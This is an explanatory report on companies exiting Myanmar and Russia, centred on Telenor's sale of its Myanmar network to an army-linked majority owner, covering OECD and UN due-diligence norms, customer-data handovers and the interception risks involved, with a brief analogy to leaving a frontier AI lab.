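# Company exits from Myanmar and Russia that handed assets to worse owners, and what they show about leaving an AI lab

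## Background: leaving a business, and who takes it over

Companies sometimes leave a country or a joint venture to avoid taking part in harm there. The business rarely disappears. Its factories, licences, customer records and trained staff stay in place under a new owner. If that owner has fewer scruples, or closer ties to the people doing the harm, the departure can leave the victims worse off. OHCHR, the United Nations human rights office, warned in *Business and Human Rights in Challenging Contexts* (2023) that a company which leaves under public pressure may improve its reputation without improving outcomes for the people affected.

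Two groups of exits in the early 2020s raised the problem on a large scale. Telenor, a phone company in which the Norwegian state holds a majority, sold its Myanmar network after the army seized power in 2021. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many Western firms gave up their Russian businesses, often to the local managers. An investor or partner who wants to leave a frontier AI lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models) faces a similar problem, because someone else takes over the stake and the lab keeps operating.

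In this report, an exit is when a company stops owning a business or being a partner in it, whether through sale, closure, surrender or seizure. Official guidance calls a voluntary exit "disengagement", but the Ethical Trading Initiative's *Responsible Disengagement* also applies that term to partial withdrawal and even a sharp cut in orders, which can hurt a supplier's workers about as much as a full withdrawal. A worse owner is one under whom an asset is likely to do more harm than it did under the previous owner. Whether a particular buyer is a worse owner has to be judged on the evidence in each case.

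### Myanmar from 2021, Russia from 2022

Much of the public record on Myanmar comes from a complaint against Telenor that Norway's National Contact Point (NCP) handled. NCPs are government-appointed bodies that deal with complaints under the guidelines for multinational companies issued by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Their findings are not legally binding.

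The history in the Norwegian NCP's *Final Statement* (2025) begins in 2011, when military rule in Myanmar formally ended and foreign investors moved in, encouraged by governments such as Norway's. The army never fully gave up power, and its 2017 campaign against the Rohingya, a persecuted minority, showed that it was still willing to use extreme brutality. In January 2021 the consultancy Article One reported to Telenor that official demands on phone companies had become more severe and more frequent over the previous year. Officials demanded internet shutdowns in two states, the blocking of independent media, records on specific users, and equipment for listening to calls in real time.

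Within two weeks of the coup on 1 February 2021, Telenor had stopped publishing the orders it received, because it feared for its staff. The new junta pressed it to switch on the interception equipment. European Union and Norwegian sanctions, in force since 2018, were an obstacle to complying, and refusing put employees at risk from an armed government. Telenor concluded that it could not stay, announced a sale in July 2021 and completed it in March 2022. The Norwegian NCP never saw the security assessments behind Telenor's account of the threats, but it found no reason to doubt that they were grave.

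After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the first pressure on foreign owners in Russia came mostly from their home countries. Western governments imposed sanctions, and campaigners called on companies to stop paying taxes to a state at war. Some demands involved more than leaving. B4Ukraine's *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence in Russia and Ukraine* lists a campaign coalition's expectations of companies, which include ending activities whose risks they cannot reduce and assessing how leaving or suspending business would affect the conflict and the people harmed by it.

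The Russian government then made leaving slow and expensive. It required official approval for sales by owners from countries it classed as "unfriendly", and later added a compulsory payment to the state budget, called an exit contribution. An April 2023 decree allowed it to place foreign-owned companies under temporary management, in which the state runs the company while the foreign owner keeps formal title.

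The harm came about differently in each country. A phone network in Myanmar was itself a surveillance tool, so much depended on who operated it and how. With a Russian brewery or dairy, the worry was more about money, such as its taxes and profits, and about who would get rich from a cheap sale.

### The ways out

Telenor considered three ways of leaving: handing its licence back to the government, switching the network off abruptly, or selling. Most owners in that position have similar options.

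In principle, a sale gives the departing owner the most say in who takes over, because the owner picks the buyer, negotiates the terms and can write conditions into the contract. A sale also keeps the service running. Telenor argued that selling would keep 18 million subscribers, along with hospitals and banks, connected and let its employees keep their jobs. But a sale needs a willing buyer and, in both Myanmar and Russia, the approval of the government whose conduct had made the owner want to leave.

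When an owner surrenders a business, the state chooses who takes it over, and can run it itself or pass it to anyone it likes. The owner does not have to find or vouch for a buyer. The owner may also get no money, though whether a seller should want the money is a separate question.

Closure is the only one of these options that aims to leave nothing for a successor, and how far it succeeds depends on what the owner can dismantle. When a phone network shuts down, its masts and data centres remain in the country, and its customers move to the networks that are left. Closure also does harm, first of all to people who lose their service or wages.

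Owners do not choose seizure, but the risk of it matters when they decide whether to sell. An owner who refuses every available buyer and waits may still end up with the state in control.

The first buyer may not be the final owner, meaning whoever controls the asset once all the linked sales are done. The buyer can resell the asset, or the government can approve the deal on condition that a local company takes a majority. That happened in Myanmar, where Telenor signed with M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, and a Myanmar firm close to the army became the majority owner. The departing company may therefore never have negotiated with the final owner, and it learns little about that owner's plans by checking the first buyer.

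### Worse than whom?

Arguments about such exits often confuse two questions. The first is whether the asset does more harm under the new owner than under the departing one. The second is how the new owner compares with whoever would have taken control if the company had left in some other way.

A made-up example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose that, after a coup, a phone network would do 4 units of harm a year under its foreign owner, 7 under the available buyer, and 9 under the army if the owner surrendered the licence. The buyer is a worse owner than the current one, but if the company has to leave, selling is still better than surrender. If surrender would instead lead to only 5 units of harm, selling would be the wrong choice, even though the buyer would behave the same way.

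Critics of an exit tend to compare the new owner with the departing one, while sellers tend to compare the exit with the other exits. Both sides can have their facts right, and they usually disagree about whether the company could have stayed. If it could, the 4 was one of its options, and the seller has to explain why it gave that up. If it couldn't, the gap between 4 and 7 measures what the country lost, but is not much help in judging what the company should have done.

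The fair comparison is with how the departing owner would have behaved had it stayed under the new conditions, because its record from better years may make it look too good. The Norwegian NCP accepted that any owner of the Myanmar network would have had to follow local law and would probably have had to obey the junta's orders. But it thought a majority owner with close ties to the junta would be more inclined to support the junta's aims actively, and would have no interest in helping customers protect themselves. On that reading, the coup explains part of the added danger and the change of owner explains the rest, though nobody has measured how much each contributed.

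Evidence comparing the sale with the other ways Telenor could have left is harder to find, because those exits never took place. Telenor gave the Norwegian NCP a human rights assessment from November 2021 that covered immediate abandonment and insolvency, but not the sale of a going concern, which Telenor chose. The NCP accepted that the sale had avoided some of the dangers listed for abandonment, but a written assessment of only the two rejected options is not enough to rank all three.

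The answer can also change during a deal. Telenor and the campaigners who complained about it agreed that selling to an international buyer carries different risks from selling to one associated with the junta, and that the human rights risks became more salient once approval depended on local ownership. A seller's comparison of its options is therefore unreliable if it was made before the seller knew who the final owner would be.

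### What the UN and the OECD expect

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) apply to every company, and the OECD Guidelines apply to multinationals based or active in the countries that have adopted them. Both mostly recommend careful preparation for an exit. Neither creates new legal duties or forbids a company from leaving because its successor may be worse.

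Both rest on human rights due diligence, a company's continuing work to find, prevent and account for harm to people connected with its business. The United Nations says the company should assess actual and possible harms, act on what it finds, track whether the action worked and report on it. The assessment has to cover risks to people, not only risks to the company's own finances or reputation. The company should repeat it before major decisions and when conditions around it change. If the company cannot address every harm at once, it should start with those that are most severe or that delay would make irreversible. Telenor and its critics agreed that all this also applies to the decision to sell a business.

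Before leaving, a company should normally try to use its leverage, the ability to change the conduct of whoever is causing the harm. It can write conditions into contracts, lobby regulators or join forces with other companies. In its 2018 *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct*, the OECD gives examples for investors, such as voting their shares and, for minority holders, writing a joint letter to the company. It adds that leverage often works only if there is a real possibility of leaving. The threat of leaving therefore gives a company influence, most of which it loses if it leaves.

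The OECD's (2023) commentary on its updated Guidelines treats disengagement as a last resort, for cases where attempts to reduce the harm have failed or have no prospect of working, or where the harm is too severe. Staying will often be preferable if the company can show a realistic prospect of improvement. Temporarily suspending the relationship is a middle option.

A company that decides to leave should assess what harm its departure may cause and take reasonable steps to prevent or reduce it. It should consult the people affected in good time. Where it can't consult them directly, the United Nations suggests consulting independent experts, including human rights defenders. The OECD also asks companies to give sufficient notice where feasible, but acknowledges that severe harm may make notice impossible.

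These expectations fit the end of a supply contract better than the sale of a whole company. A company can notify a supplier by letter, but giving notice that a phone network is for sale may alert a junta. Buyers and sellers usually keep their negotiations secret, and the Norwegian NCP acknowledged that confidentiality rules can restrict consultation. The seller also has less time to prevent harm. The OECD observes that a company may have less power to monitor or influence harm once it has sold a product or service, so precautions before and at the point of sale matter more. The same seems to hold at least as strongly for the sale of a business, since the seller keeps no control unless the contract provides for some.

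In a passage that the Norwegian NCP quotes, OHCHR recommends that companies prepare for exit when they start operations and agree in advance on arrangements for service providers and staff. Telenor had no exit strategy before the coup.

### Who owes remedy

When harm has already happened, what a company owes depends on how it was involved. The UN and the OECD distinguish three kinds of involvement.

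| Involvement | Meaning | What the company should do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own activities are enough to produce the harm | Stop or prevent it | Provide it or cooperate in it |
| Contributing | The company adds substantially to a harm, together with others or by helping or encouraging them | End its contribution and use leverage on what remains | Provide it or cooperate in it |
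| Directly linked | A business partner does the harm, and it connects to the company's operations, products or services | Use leverage on the partner | No duty to provide it, though the company may take part |

The OECD gives examples of causing harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it. A company that bribes a foreign official causes harm. An investor contributes to harm if it sits on the board of a steel plant and votes against equipment to clean the plant's waste water, and the run-off then pollutes a community's drinking water. Looking into the risk and backing another way of treating the water would have moved the investor away from contributing. A manufacturer whose products contain cobalt mined by children, several suppliers away, is directly linked to child labour even if it has no contract with the mine. Which of these categories a shareholder falls into therefore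 depends on what it does with its shares.

Whether a contribution is substantial depends partly on how far the company's activity raised the risk of harm, how far the company could or should have foreseen the harm, and whether anything the company did reduced it. Merely creating the general conditions in which harm is possible does not necessarily count as a substantial contribution. The Norwegian NCP regards contribution and direct linkage as two ends of a continuum, and holds that how much a company must do to help repair the harm depends on the nature and extent of its involvement.

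For a company that has sold its business, foreseeability and precautions are fairly ordinary matters of evidence. It is harder to judge whether the sale increased the risk, because the OECD does not specify what to compare a sale with. Selling to a worse owner raises the risk compared with the risk under the departing owner, but may lower it compared with surrendering the business to an army.

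## How Telenor's Myanmar business came to a buyer close to the army

Telenor has always defended its sale as less harmful than surrendering the licence or switching off the network. That defence looked stronger in July 2021, when the buyer was a Lebanese company, than in March 2022. By then the junta had insisted on a majority owner from Myanmar, and a firm with army ties was set to take control. Telenor did not choose that firm and never spoke to it, but completed the sale knowing its role.

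### Ruling out surrender and shutdown

Around two in the morning on 1 February 2021, the day of the coup, soldiers forced their way into Telenor Myanmar's data centres. In Mandalay they ripped out cables and fire-fighting systems. Telenor (2025) described the raid in a letter to the Norwegian NCP, which also explained why the company sold the business. A steering committee took over daily management of the crisis, and by early March it had agreed to prioritise keeping staff safe, keeping the network available to customers, being as open as possible about military orders, and safeguarding the business. The committee also decided not to switch on the interception equipment.

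The committee then considered the ways Telenor could leave. Telenor believes the military would have refused to take the licence back, so the company would have had no orderly way out. If it had switched off the network, its employees and its suppliers' workers would have lost their income in a country close to civil war, and Telenor feared that the army would imprison or even kill staff in revenge. In its statement at the end of the mediation with the campaigners, Telenor (2024) linked an abrupt shutdown to one emergency, in which the junta forced it to start intercepting calls.

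The authorities also stopped key foreign managers from leaving Myanmar after Telenor refused to activate interception. One Norwegian executive waited ten months for permission, according to Myanmar Now's *Military-linked conglomerate set to own 80% of Telenor Myanmar*. Telenor maintains that only a sale came with guarantees that the managers could leave. Joseph Wilde-Ramsing of SOMO, the Dutch research centre that brought the complaint on behalf of 474 Myanmar organisations, objected that the travel ban was a matter for the Norwegian government and should not have influenced the sale. It is impossible to know whether diplomats could have got them out without a sale.

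The junta made clear to Telenor that it wanted a sale and a working network. Telenor cites this as proof that it had no real choice, and it also shows how weak Telenor's bargaining position was. The junta had to approve the buyer and was holding some of Telenor's managers. It could turn down one buyer and wait for one it preferred without losing much.

### The deal with M1 Group

The junta had set a deadline for activating interception, so Telenor sold in a hurry. There were few potential buyers, partly because of the sanctions on interception equipment. Telenor ran an integrity check on each, investigating its ownership, conduct and legal exposure. It picked M1 Group because it was international, had experience in telecoms and intended to stay in Myanmar for the long term.

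On 8 July 2021 Telenor announced that M1 would buy all the shares in its Myanmar subsidiary for $105 million, paying $55 million of that over five years. Telenor put the implied enterprise value at about $600 million. That figure adds the business's debts and similar obligations to the price of the shares and subtracts its cash, so M1 was apparently also taking on roughly $500 million in net obligations. Telenor had already written the subsidiary's value down to zero, according to AFP's *Telenor finalises sales of Myanmar subsidiary* (2022).

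M1 hardly needed its own money for the first payment. At closing, Telenor reported that it had received $50 million but that its cash had fallen by about 1.5 billion Norwegian kroner, because the sale included the subsidiary's bank balance. This implies a balance of nearly 2 billion kroner, or a little over $200 million, which is about twice the full price. Telenor later confirmed that it left behind more cash than it received for the sale, and called the purchase self-funded. Money in Myanmar bank accounts after a coup was probably worth much less to a foreign company than the same sum in Oslo. Even so, the figures fit Telenor's claim that it did not sell for financial reasons.

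It is unclear whether M1 has paid any of the remaining $55 million, which was due in yearly instalments of $11 million. When the sale closed, Telenor left this money out of its accounts because the situation in Myanmar was uncertain. In August 2024, when two instalments had probably fallen due, Telenor gave the price of the completed sale as $50 million. This suggests that M1 had paid none of the rest, though Telenor may only have worded it loosely.

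M1 worried the campaigners. The news site Trends MENA described it as a company led by Najib Mikati, a former prime minister of Lebanon. Internet in Myanmar, a small trade site, listed M1's dealings with authoritarian governments in Syria, Sudan and Yemen, and reported that it won a Syrian phone licence in 2000, weeks after Bashar al-Assad came to power. Telenor considered M1's telecoms experience an advantage. The campaigners recalled in SOMO's *Telenor failed to respect human rights in Myanmar sale* that they thought Telenor had not looked hard enough at the investment ties of M1's owner. Their complaint also noted that an M1 subsidiary held 6.44% of MTN, a phone company facing two lawsuits, but this is weak evidence of how M1 would run a network. The junta never let M1 become sole owner in Myanmar, so nobody learned how it would have behaved in that role.

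### The junta demands a local majority

Reuters reported on 9 November 2021 that the sale had stalled because the junta wanted a local buyer to take part. The Norwegian NCP found that Telenor knew from that month that M1 would probably have to resell a majority of the shares to Shwe Byain Phyu, a Myanmar conglomerate. Telenor has been less specific, writing only that it heard of the requirement some time before the sale closed.

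Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the generals had turned down a sale to M1 alone (Mcpherson and Potkin, *Myanmar junta backs Telenor unit sale*, January 2022). The generals had then privately approved a partnership between M1 and Shwe Byain Phyu. Other Myanmar firms had shown interest, and it isn't clear whether M1 found its own partner or the generals steered it to one.

Telenor stayed out of these talks, so it could truthfully say that it had played no part in selecting Shwe Byain Phyu. But it did help the deal in one way. Inside Telecom's *Telenor gir tommelen opp for burmesisk majoritetseier* revealed a letter in which Telenor assured the military government that the contract did not stop M1 from reselling the majority to a Myanmar company. A Telenor spokesperson told the site that the agreement did not regulate what M1 did with the shares once it owned them.

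In early February 2022, dozens of Telenor Myanmar employees wrote to the chair of Telenor's board, asking her to stop the sale and complaining that the company had not kept them informed. The telecoms regulator approved the sale later that month. Managers did not tell staff who the majority owner would be until the investment commission gave the final approval in mid-March. Telenor closed the sale on 25 March.

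The buyer was Investcom, a Singapore company that M1 had set up for the purchase. When Telenor announced the approval, it said that Shwe Byain Phyu had already acquired 49% of Investcom and that M1 would sell the firm another 31% after closing. This probably explains why some reports from the time gave the local firm's stake as 49% and others as 80%. Mizzima (2024), a Myanmar news outlet, later reported that Shwe Byain Phyu had held 80%, so the sale of the further 31% seems to have gone ahead. The table gives the stakes at each point, assuming that M1 held the rest.

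| Point in time | M1 Group | Local shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of July 2021 | 100% | None |
| Closing on 25 March 2022 | 51% | Shwe Byain Phyu, 49% |
| After the second share sale | 20% | Shwe Byain Phyu, 80% |
| From January 2024 | 20% | Myancom Holding, 80% |

In its 2025 letter, Telenor insisted that it had sold the business wholly to M1, and that M1's deal with its partner, Shwe Byain Phyu, was only a potential later transaction. Telenor is right about who signed the contract, but by the day the sale closed, Shwe Byain Phyu already owned almost half of the company that took over the network.

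### Shwe Byain Phyu and its successor

Shwe Byain Phyu started in 1996, distributing petroleum products. Its founder, Thein Win Zaw, began working with the generals under an earlier junta and had done business with them for more than 25 years, according to Myanmar Now's *The crony who will control Telenor Myanmar's customer data*. Reuters also reported that he had a stake in Mytel, the military-owned phone operator. The company did not respond when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks company conduct, asked it about that allegation, according to the centre's *Shwe Byain Phyu Group did not respond*.

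Canada sanctioned the group and its founder after the sale, on 31 October 2023, and the United States did so on 31 January 2024, according to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Military Cronies and Companies in Burma* (2024). *OFAC imposes six designations* (2024), a summary by the law firm Willkie, explains that the United States acted because the group works with or for Myanmar Economic Holdings, an army conglomerate that the United States had sanctioned in 2021. The United States also sanctioned Thein Win Zaw's wife and two adult children.

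Telenor's consultants screened Shwe Byain Phyu and its owners in 2022 and correctly found no sanctions against them. It would be unfair to fault Telenor for not foreseeing the later sanctions, but they mostly confirmed what was already public knowledge from the Myanmar press before the sale closed, that the buyer was close to the junta.

ATOM Myanmar (2024), as the network is now called, later announced that Shwe Byain Phyu had sold its stake to a company named Myancom Holding between December 2023 and January 2024. Thein Win Zaw and two relatives left the board, and one of the three also stepped down as deputy chief executive. The American sanctions covered any company in which the group owned half or more, so an 80% stake would have brought the network's parent company under them. The sale was completed weeks before 1 March 2024, the deadline that OFAC's *General License No. 6* set for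 others to wind down their dealings with such companies.

ATOM did not name the people behind Myancom. Mizzima reported that Thein Win Zaw owned more than 20 companies in the names of family members. This gives some reason to be suspicious of a sale with this timing, but it is not evidence that he controls Myancom. The final owner was reasonably clear from 2022 to the end of 2023 but is now uncertain. According to Telenor, M1 was still a co-owner in January 2025 and took an active part in running the company.

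### Losing the fourth independent operator

When Telenor answered the campaigners' complaint in August 2021, it argued, among other things, that a sale would preserve a fourth mobile operator independent of the military regime. That independence matters because an owner without close ties to the army can question an irregular order, publicize it, or at least not volunteer anything. It also gives people who distrust the army's own operator somewhere else to buy a SIM card.

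The local-majority condition removed that benefit, because the network's controlling shareholder would be a firm that had prospered alongside the generals. If Reuters was right, the firm's chairman had also invested in the army's operator. The Norwegian NCP concluded that Telenor's original justification no longer held, and Telenor seems to have quietly dropped it. In the 2025 letter, Telenor credited the sale with a "continued fourth network" but no longer called the network "independent".

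Telenor's other reasons for selling still held. The network stayed on, the business remained a going concern with jobs to offer, and the foreign managers got out. These are good reasons to prefer a sale to a shutdown, but weaker reasons to prefer a sale to a surrender, because the main advantage of selling over surrendering is that the owner picks its successor. The generals took over most of that choice when they rejected M1 as sole owner and approved a partner they liked. The sale still offered an orderly handover, some money and a minority stake for M1, but it no longer kept people close to the army away from the network.

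Telenor would answer that surrender was never an option. If so, the only real alternative to selling was a shutdown. The case for selling over shutting down is strong for the employees but much less clear for customers the junta was looking for.

### An integrity check in place of a human rights assessment

Telenor responded to the news about Shwe Byain Phyu by running an integrity check on the firm, covering human rights and sanctions. It also met M1 to discuss good practice and gave the company a presentation on responsible business in Myanmar. M1 said in conversation that it hoped to carry on Telenor's human rights work, and after the takeover M1 Group publicly promised to run the network in a "socially responsible way". ATOM's code of conduct has a section on human rights.

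Every one of these exchanges was with M1. Telenor had no contact with the company that was about to hold 80%.

The Norwegian NCP thought Telenor should have started a new, thorough human rights assessment of the sale because of the new majority owner, reassessing the risks to employees, customers and others and looking for every possible way to reduce them. An integrity check is no substitute, because it covers only whether a business partner is fit to deal with. An army-linked firm that no government has sanctioned can pass one while its customers are in serious danger.

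Telenor says it did carry out a broad risk assessment of the sale that covered human rights, but that the assessment was mixed with confidential material and could not be shared without endangering people. It has since accepted that it should write up such assessments separately. The NCP only accepts evidence that it can also show to the complainants, so Telenor may have done work that is missing from the NCP's file. There are still reasons to think Telenor's assessment had a gap. The integrity check was the only inquiry after the news about Shwe Byain Phyu that Telenor told the NCP about, and Telenor said the check had not significantly changed its human rights assessment of the sale.

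The impact assessment that Telenor did hand over left out the sale, even though Telenor updated it on 18 November 2021, nine days after Reuters had reported the junta's condition. Telenor said it had assessed abandonment separately because that scenario threatened such severe and widespread harm. That is a sensible reason to study abandonment, but it does not explain the lack of a similar document on the sale, the option Telenor was pursuing.

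Telenor also did not consult the people most at risk. It counted at least 125 calls and meetings about human rights in Myanmar during 2021, with civil society groups, investors, authorities and others. But the NCP received nothing to suggest that these included people directly at risk or any of the 474 organisations behind the complaint. Those organisations raised strong concerns about Shwe Byain Phyu in January 2022, two months before the sale closed. Formal mediation with them began only in June, because Telenor wanted its staff safely out of the country first.

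### A contract without conditions

As far as the Norwegian NCP could establish, Telenor did not ask M1 to accept any human rights terms in the contract. The NCP held that Telenor should at least have required M1 to adopt specific policies and procedures committing it to operate as responsibly as possible in a country in conflict, and that an expression of good intentions was not enough.

This is a modest demand, and it may have achieved little. Shwe Byain Phyu was not a party to the contract, so unless M1 had to pass the terms on to any later shareholder, they would have bound only M1, which was about to become a 20% owner. Telenor, having left the country, would also have struggled to enforce them against a majority owner with connections in the junta.

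An outright ban on resale would have been more direct, but it would have conflicted with the junta's condition, and the deal would have collapsed unless Telenor dropped the ban. In effect, the ban would have given Telenor a right to withdraw from the sale and either shut the business down or wait. Telenor may have had that right anyway. The sale closed more than four months after the condition was first reported, but Telenor has withheld details of the sale on security grounds, so outsiders can't tell whether it could have withdrawn.

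A financial incentive might have worked better than a ban. M1 owed Telenor $55 million that Telenor did not count on receiving, and the network would depend on Telenor's technical services for six months after the sale closed. Telenor could have offered to forgive part of the debt in return for something like regular access for an outside auditor. M1 might have refused, or the junta might have forbidden it, but there is no sign that Telenor tried.

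### Would any owner have obeyed the junta?

Telenor's main reply is that the sale did not change the risk to customers' privacy, because any operator in Myanmar has to comply with the authorities' demands. If Telenor had surrendered the licence or shut the network down, subscribers would have moved to the remaining operators, which faced the same demands.

This argument has considerable merit. The NCP accepted the point about orders, and Telenor itself had been handing over customer records since the coup. Standards therefore fell less between Telenor and its successor than the phrase "sold to a crony" suggests.

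But the reply covers only what the junta orders. Owners also decide how closely to examine a request, how long to keep records, whether to help customers protect themselves, and whether to offer the authorities more than they ask for. The NCP expected an owner close to the junta to behave worse on these matters. The contrast is a little weaker because the NCP found that Telenor itself had not taught its customers how to protect themselves from misuse of their data.

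The one demand Telenor had firmly refused was real-time interception, and it insists that no other operator could have kept refusing without severe consequences for its staff. By Telenor's own argument, then, any buyer would probably have ended up using the interception equipment, and M1 was never going to protect customers from it. As sole owner, M1 could have offered some distance from the army in everything short of a direct order. That was worth having, but Telenor lost it when the junta required majority local ownership.

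### No exit plan before the coup

By November 2021 Telenor had little bargaining power left, and the Norwegian NCP traced part of this weakness to the years before the coup. When Telenor entered Myanmar, its advisers had judged that the country was reforming, and its risk assessments never considered a return to full military rule. Telenor first discussed ways of leaving in February 2021, after soldiers had already entered its data centres.

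The NCP found Telenor's lack of an exit strategy striking, because a forced exit was a foreseeable risk even without a coup. Telenor had identified interception as a serious human rights risk before it bid for a licence, and had resolved never to activate it without proper legal safeguards. The authorities had been pressing for it for years. A company whose host government keeps pressing it to do something it has ruled out ought to have some idea of how it would leave. The NCP did not rule that the OECD Guidelines strictly required an exit strategy at the time, but it recommended that Telenor prepare one before entering any new market.

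In its internal review, Telenor agreed that exit planning would be useful but doubted that it would have changed much in practice, while the NCP was sure that it would have. Telenor's doubt seems justified about who ended up with the network, since no plan could have stopped the junta from demanding majority local ownership. But preparation could have reduced the pressure the junta was able to apply and the amount of data a new owner would inherit. The NCP suggested well-prepared evacuation plans, alliances with other companies to gain influence over the military, and storing less customer data. If its foreign managers had already been abroad, Telenor would have had one less reason to accept whichever buyer the generals approved.

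## The customer records and interception equipment that went with the sale

The sale of Telenor Myanmar gave its new owners stored records on about 18 million customers and a German-made system for listening to calls. The junta could use both to find its opponents. For more than a year before the sale closed, Telenor had already been handing over the records of particular people when the junta asked for them.

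### What a call record reveals

Historical customer data is the stored record of who called whom, when and from where, without the content of the calls. An operator collects most of it by running a network, because it has to know which tower a phone is using in order to connect a call, and who made the call in order to charge for it. Telenor confirmed that its records covered phone use and the towers each SIM card connected to, but no conversations or message texts. SOMO's *Telenor’s role in severe human rights violations in Myanmar* also lists customers' names, home addresses, ID numbers, e-wallets, and Facebook and bank accounts among the information Telenor stored.

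The police can learn a lot from customer records. Suppose they have the phone number of a woman they suspect of organising protests and ask the operator for one week of her records.

| When | What the phone did | Nearest tower |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 21:40 | Called number B for six minutes | Her home district |
| Tuesday, 06:15 | Texted numbers B, C and D within two minutes | Her home district |
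| Tuesday, 09:05 | Took a 20-second call from C | Market square |
| Tuesday, 23:30 | Called B for one minute | Eastern suburb |
| Wednesday to Friday, around midnight | One short call each night, to B or C | Eastern suburb |

A protest started in the market square at nine on Tuesday. The police can guess that B, C and D helped to organise it, and the registration details give them three names and addresses. They can also see that the woman has stopped sleeping at home. The eastern suburb alone doesn't narrow the search much, because a tower may serve thousands of households. But D lives there, and since Tuesday the woman has stopped contacting D, perhaps because they are now in the same flat.

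Nobody has listened to a call, and the police may be wrong about D, who could be an aunt with no interest in politics. Such records expose everyone around a suspect, so the junta could have endangered more people than those whose records it requested.

### Why the records passed with the company

M1 Group bought the shares of the Myanmar subsidiary, which held the data centres and everything stored in them both before and after the sale. Nobody had to copy a database or send it to the buyer, because in a share sale the company keeps everything the seller doesn't remove first.

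In SOMO's *Complainants' responses to NCP questions for final statement* (2025), the campaigners argued that Telenor should have restructured the deal so that the buyer got the phone towers and other physical equipment but no customer metadata. Taken literally, this would have been hard to reconcile with the junta's insistence on a working network, because an operator needs to know who its current customers are and how much credit they have.

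Old traffic records, such as a log of calls made in 2018, are of little use to someone running a network in 2022. Telenor wrote that the company relied on the systems holding the data, which is a good reason to keep the systems but a weaker one to keep years of old logs. It has also argued that local rules obliged it to store customer data for several years (Greig, 2026, *Norway announces investigations into telecom Telenor’s work with Myanmar junta*). In January 2025 the campaigners still did not know whether that obligation came from a statute, a contract or an order by the junta. SOMO also suspected that some kinds of metadata fell outside any such rule.

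### What Telenor handed over before the sale

The Norwegian NCP counted 9 official requests for historical data in 2014 and 64 in 2018, and the number more than doubled between 2019 and 2021. Telenor published the share it complied with for the last three years, so readers can estimate how many it did not meet.

| Year | Requests | Share met | Requests not met (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 70 | 86% | 10 |
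| 2020 | 97 | 94% | 6 |
| 2021 | 153 | 96% | 6 |

The 96% figure for 2021 is a misleading guide to what happened under the junta, because the Norwegian NCP found that Telenor met every request for historical data after the coup. Both figures can be right, since 2021 includes January, when the elected government was still in office. But all six unmet requests would then have to date from January, as many as in all of 2020. That is a little odd, though demands had been growing, and Telenor may have counted some requests differently.

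Telenor had seldom refused requests before the coup either. But Article One had found that the earlier requests mainly concerned serious crimes, and police in democracies make such requests too. After the coup, the people making the requests were trying to crush the opposition, so a similar rate of compliance could do far more harm.

In its manual, Telenor told staff to refer unusual or risky requests to their superiors, if necessary as far as the chief executive and a task force of specialists. According to SOMO, plaintiffs now suing Telenor for compensation allege that in two cases internal assessments concluded that handing over the data would infringe human rights, and that the company complied anyway. If so, the procedure identified the danger but did not lead Telenor to refuse the requests.

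In August 2025 Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, reported, based on internal Telenor documents, that about 1,300 customers were affected and that nearly 500 of them risked arrest if Telenor shared their data. The junta planned to use the information to arrest people and jail them for three to seven years, according to TRT World's *Norwegian telecom company shared personal data with military junta in Myanmar* (2025). The material included names, addresses, call logs, information about text messages and last known locations. One case involved Aung San Suu Kyi, the elected leader the army had overthrown, and others involved celebrities and young people who supported her.

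The Norwegian NCP understood the 1,300 as the number of customers whose data Telenor delivered, but TRT World reported that it also included customers whose phones Telenor had blocked. The number whose records Telenor shared may therefore be lower, though probably not by much, because the plaintiffs allege that the company shared data linked to at least 1,253 phone numbers. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Fakta om Telenors virksomhet i Myanmar*, a Norwegian fact sheet drawing partly on NRK, reports that the people whose data the company gave to the junta included hundreds of opposition members and others at risk of arrest. Telenor has had the chance to dispute NRK's numbers but has not told the NCP that they are wrong.

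The number of requests is much smaller because one request could cover several people. Myanmar Now's *Telenor has shared sensitive customer data with military since the coup* cites a source who said the junta had made at least 200 requests in twelve months. This doesn't necessarily contradict the official figure of 153, because the twelve months ran into 2022, and Telenor published no Myanmar figure for that year.

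What the junta did with the records is harder to establish. The plaintiffs allege that Telenor handed over the call logs of Phyo Zeya Thaw, a hip-hop singer turned lawmaker, shortly before his arrest. The German broadcaster DW reported that the junta hanged him and three other activists in 2022. The Norwegian NCP did not investigate individual cases. It thought Telenor's records, alongside other information, had probably helped the authorities identify and persecute people, though the records may not have been decisive or even necessary.

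Telenor does not deny sharing the data. Jon Omund Revhaug, who ran Telenor Myanmar during and after the coup, told NRK that refusing the military's orders would have exposed employees to mortal danger. But the Norwegian NCP thought it improbable that the risk to staff outweighed every possible measure to protect customers in every case. It found no sign that Telenor had weighed the risks to staff against those measures case by case.

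### What a worse owner could add

Telenor owned the whole company when all of this happened, so the harm to the 1,300 customers is Telenor's responsibility and not a result of selling to an army-linked firm. Telenor had already complied with every formal request for records, so Shwe Byain Phyu could not have been more compliant with such requests.

This weakens the claim that the new owner was worse but does not disprove it. The 1,300 were roughly one in 14,000 of the company's 18 million or so customers. The sale put the records of all the others under the control of a firm close to the generals.

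The difference matters because a request for one person's records must start with a name or number, while a search of the whole archive can start with a place. In the invented example, an officer could list every phone near the market square at nine on Tuesday, remove those that are there every morning, and so identify likely protesters whom nobody had suspected before. An owner who wanted to please the junta could allow such searches without written requests, which would leave much less paper for journalists to find than Telenor did.

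Telenor's ownership gave only limited protection against this. Soldiers had broken into the data centres on the first day of the coup and could have come back for the tapes. Yet the junta kept sending requests for nearly fourteen months, which suggests that it found relying on the operator easier than searching the archive itself. A reluctant operator could at least limit its cooperation.

### Could Telenor have erased the records?

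Telenor says it considered deleting the customer records under each of its exit options and rejected the idea every time. The data centre was in an area under martial law, where employees who deleted records risked the death penalty or execution without trial. Telenor kept the records digitally and on tape, so erasing them would have taken a long time, and the army would most likely have noticed before employees finished. Telenor considered deletion almost futile if it abandoned the network suddenly, because it would have had so little time.

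These fears seem well founded. Deleting the data remotely from Norway would not have solved the problem, because someone on site had to deal with the tapes, and the army would have punished whoever it could reach.

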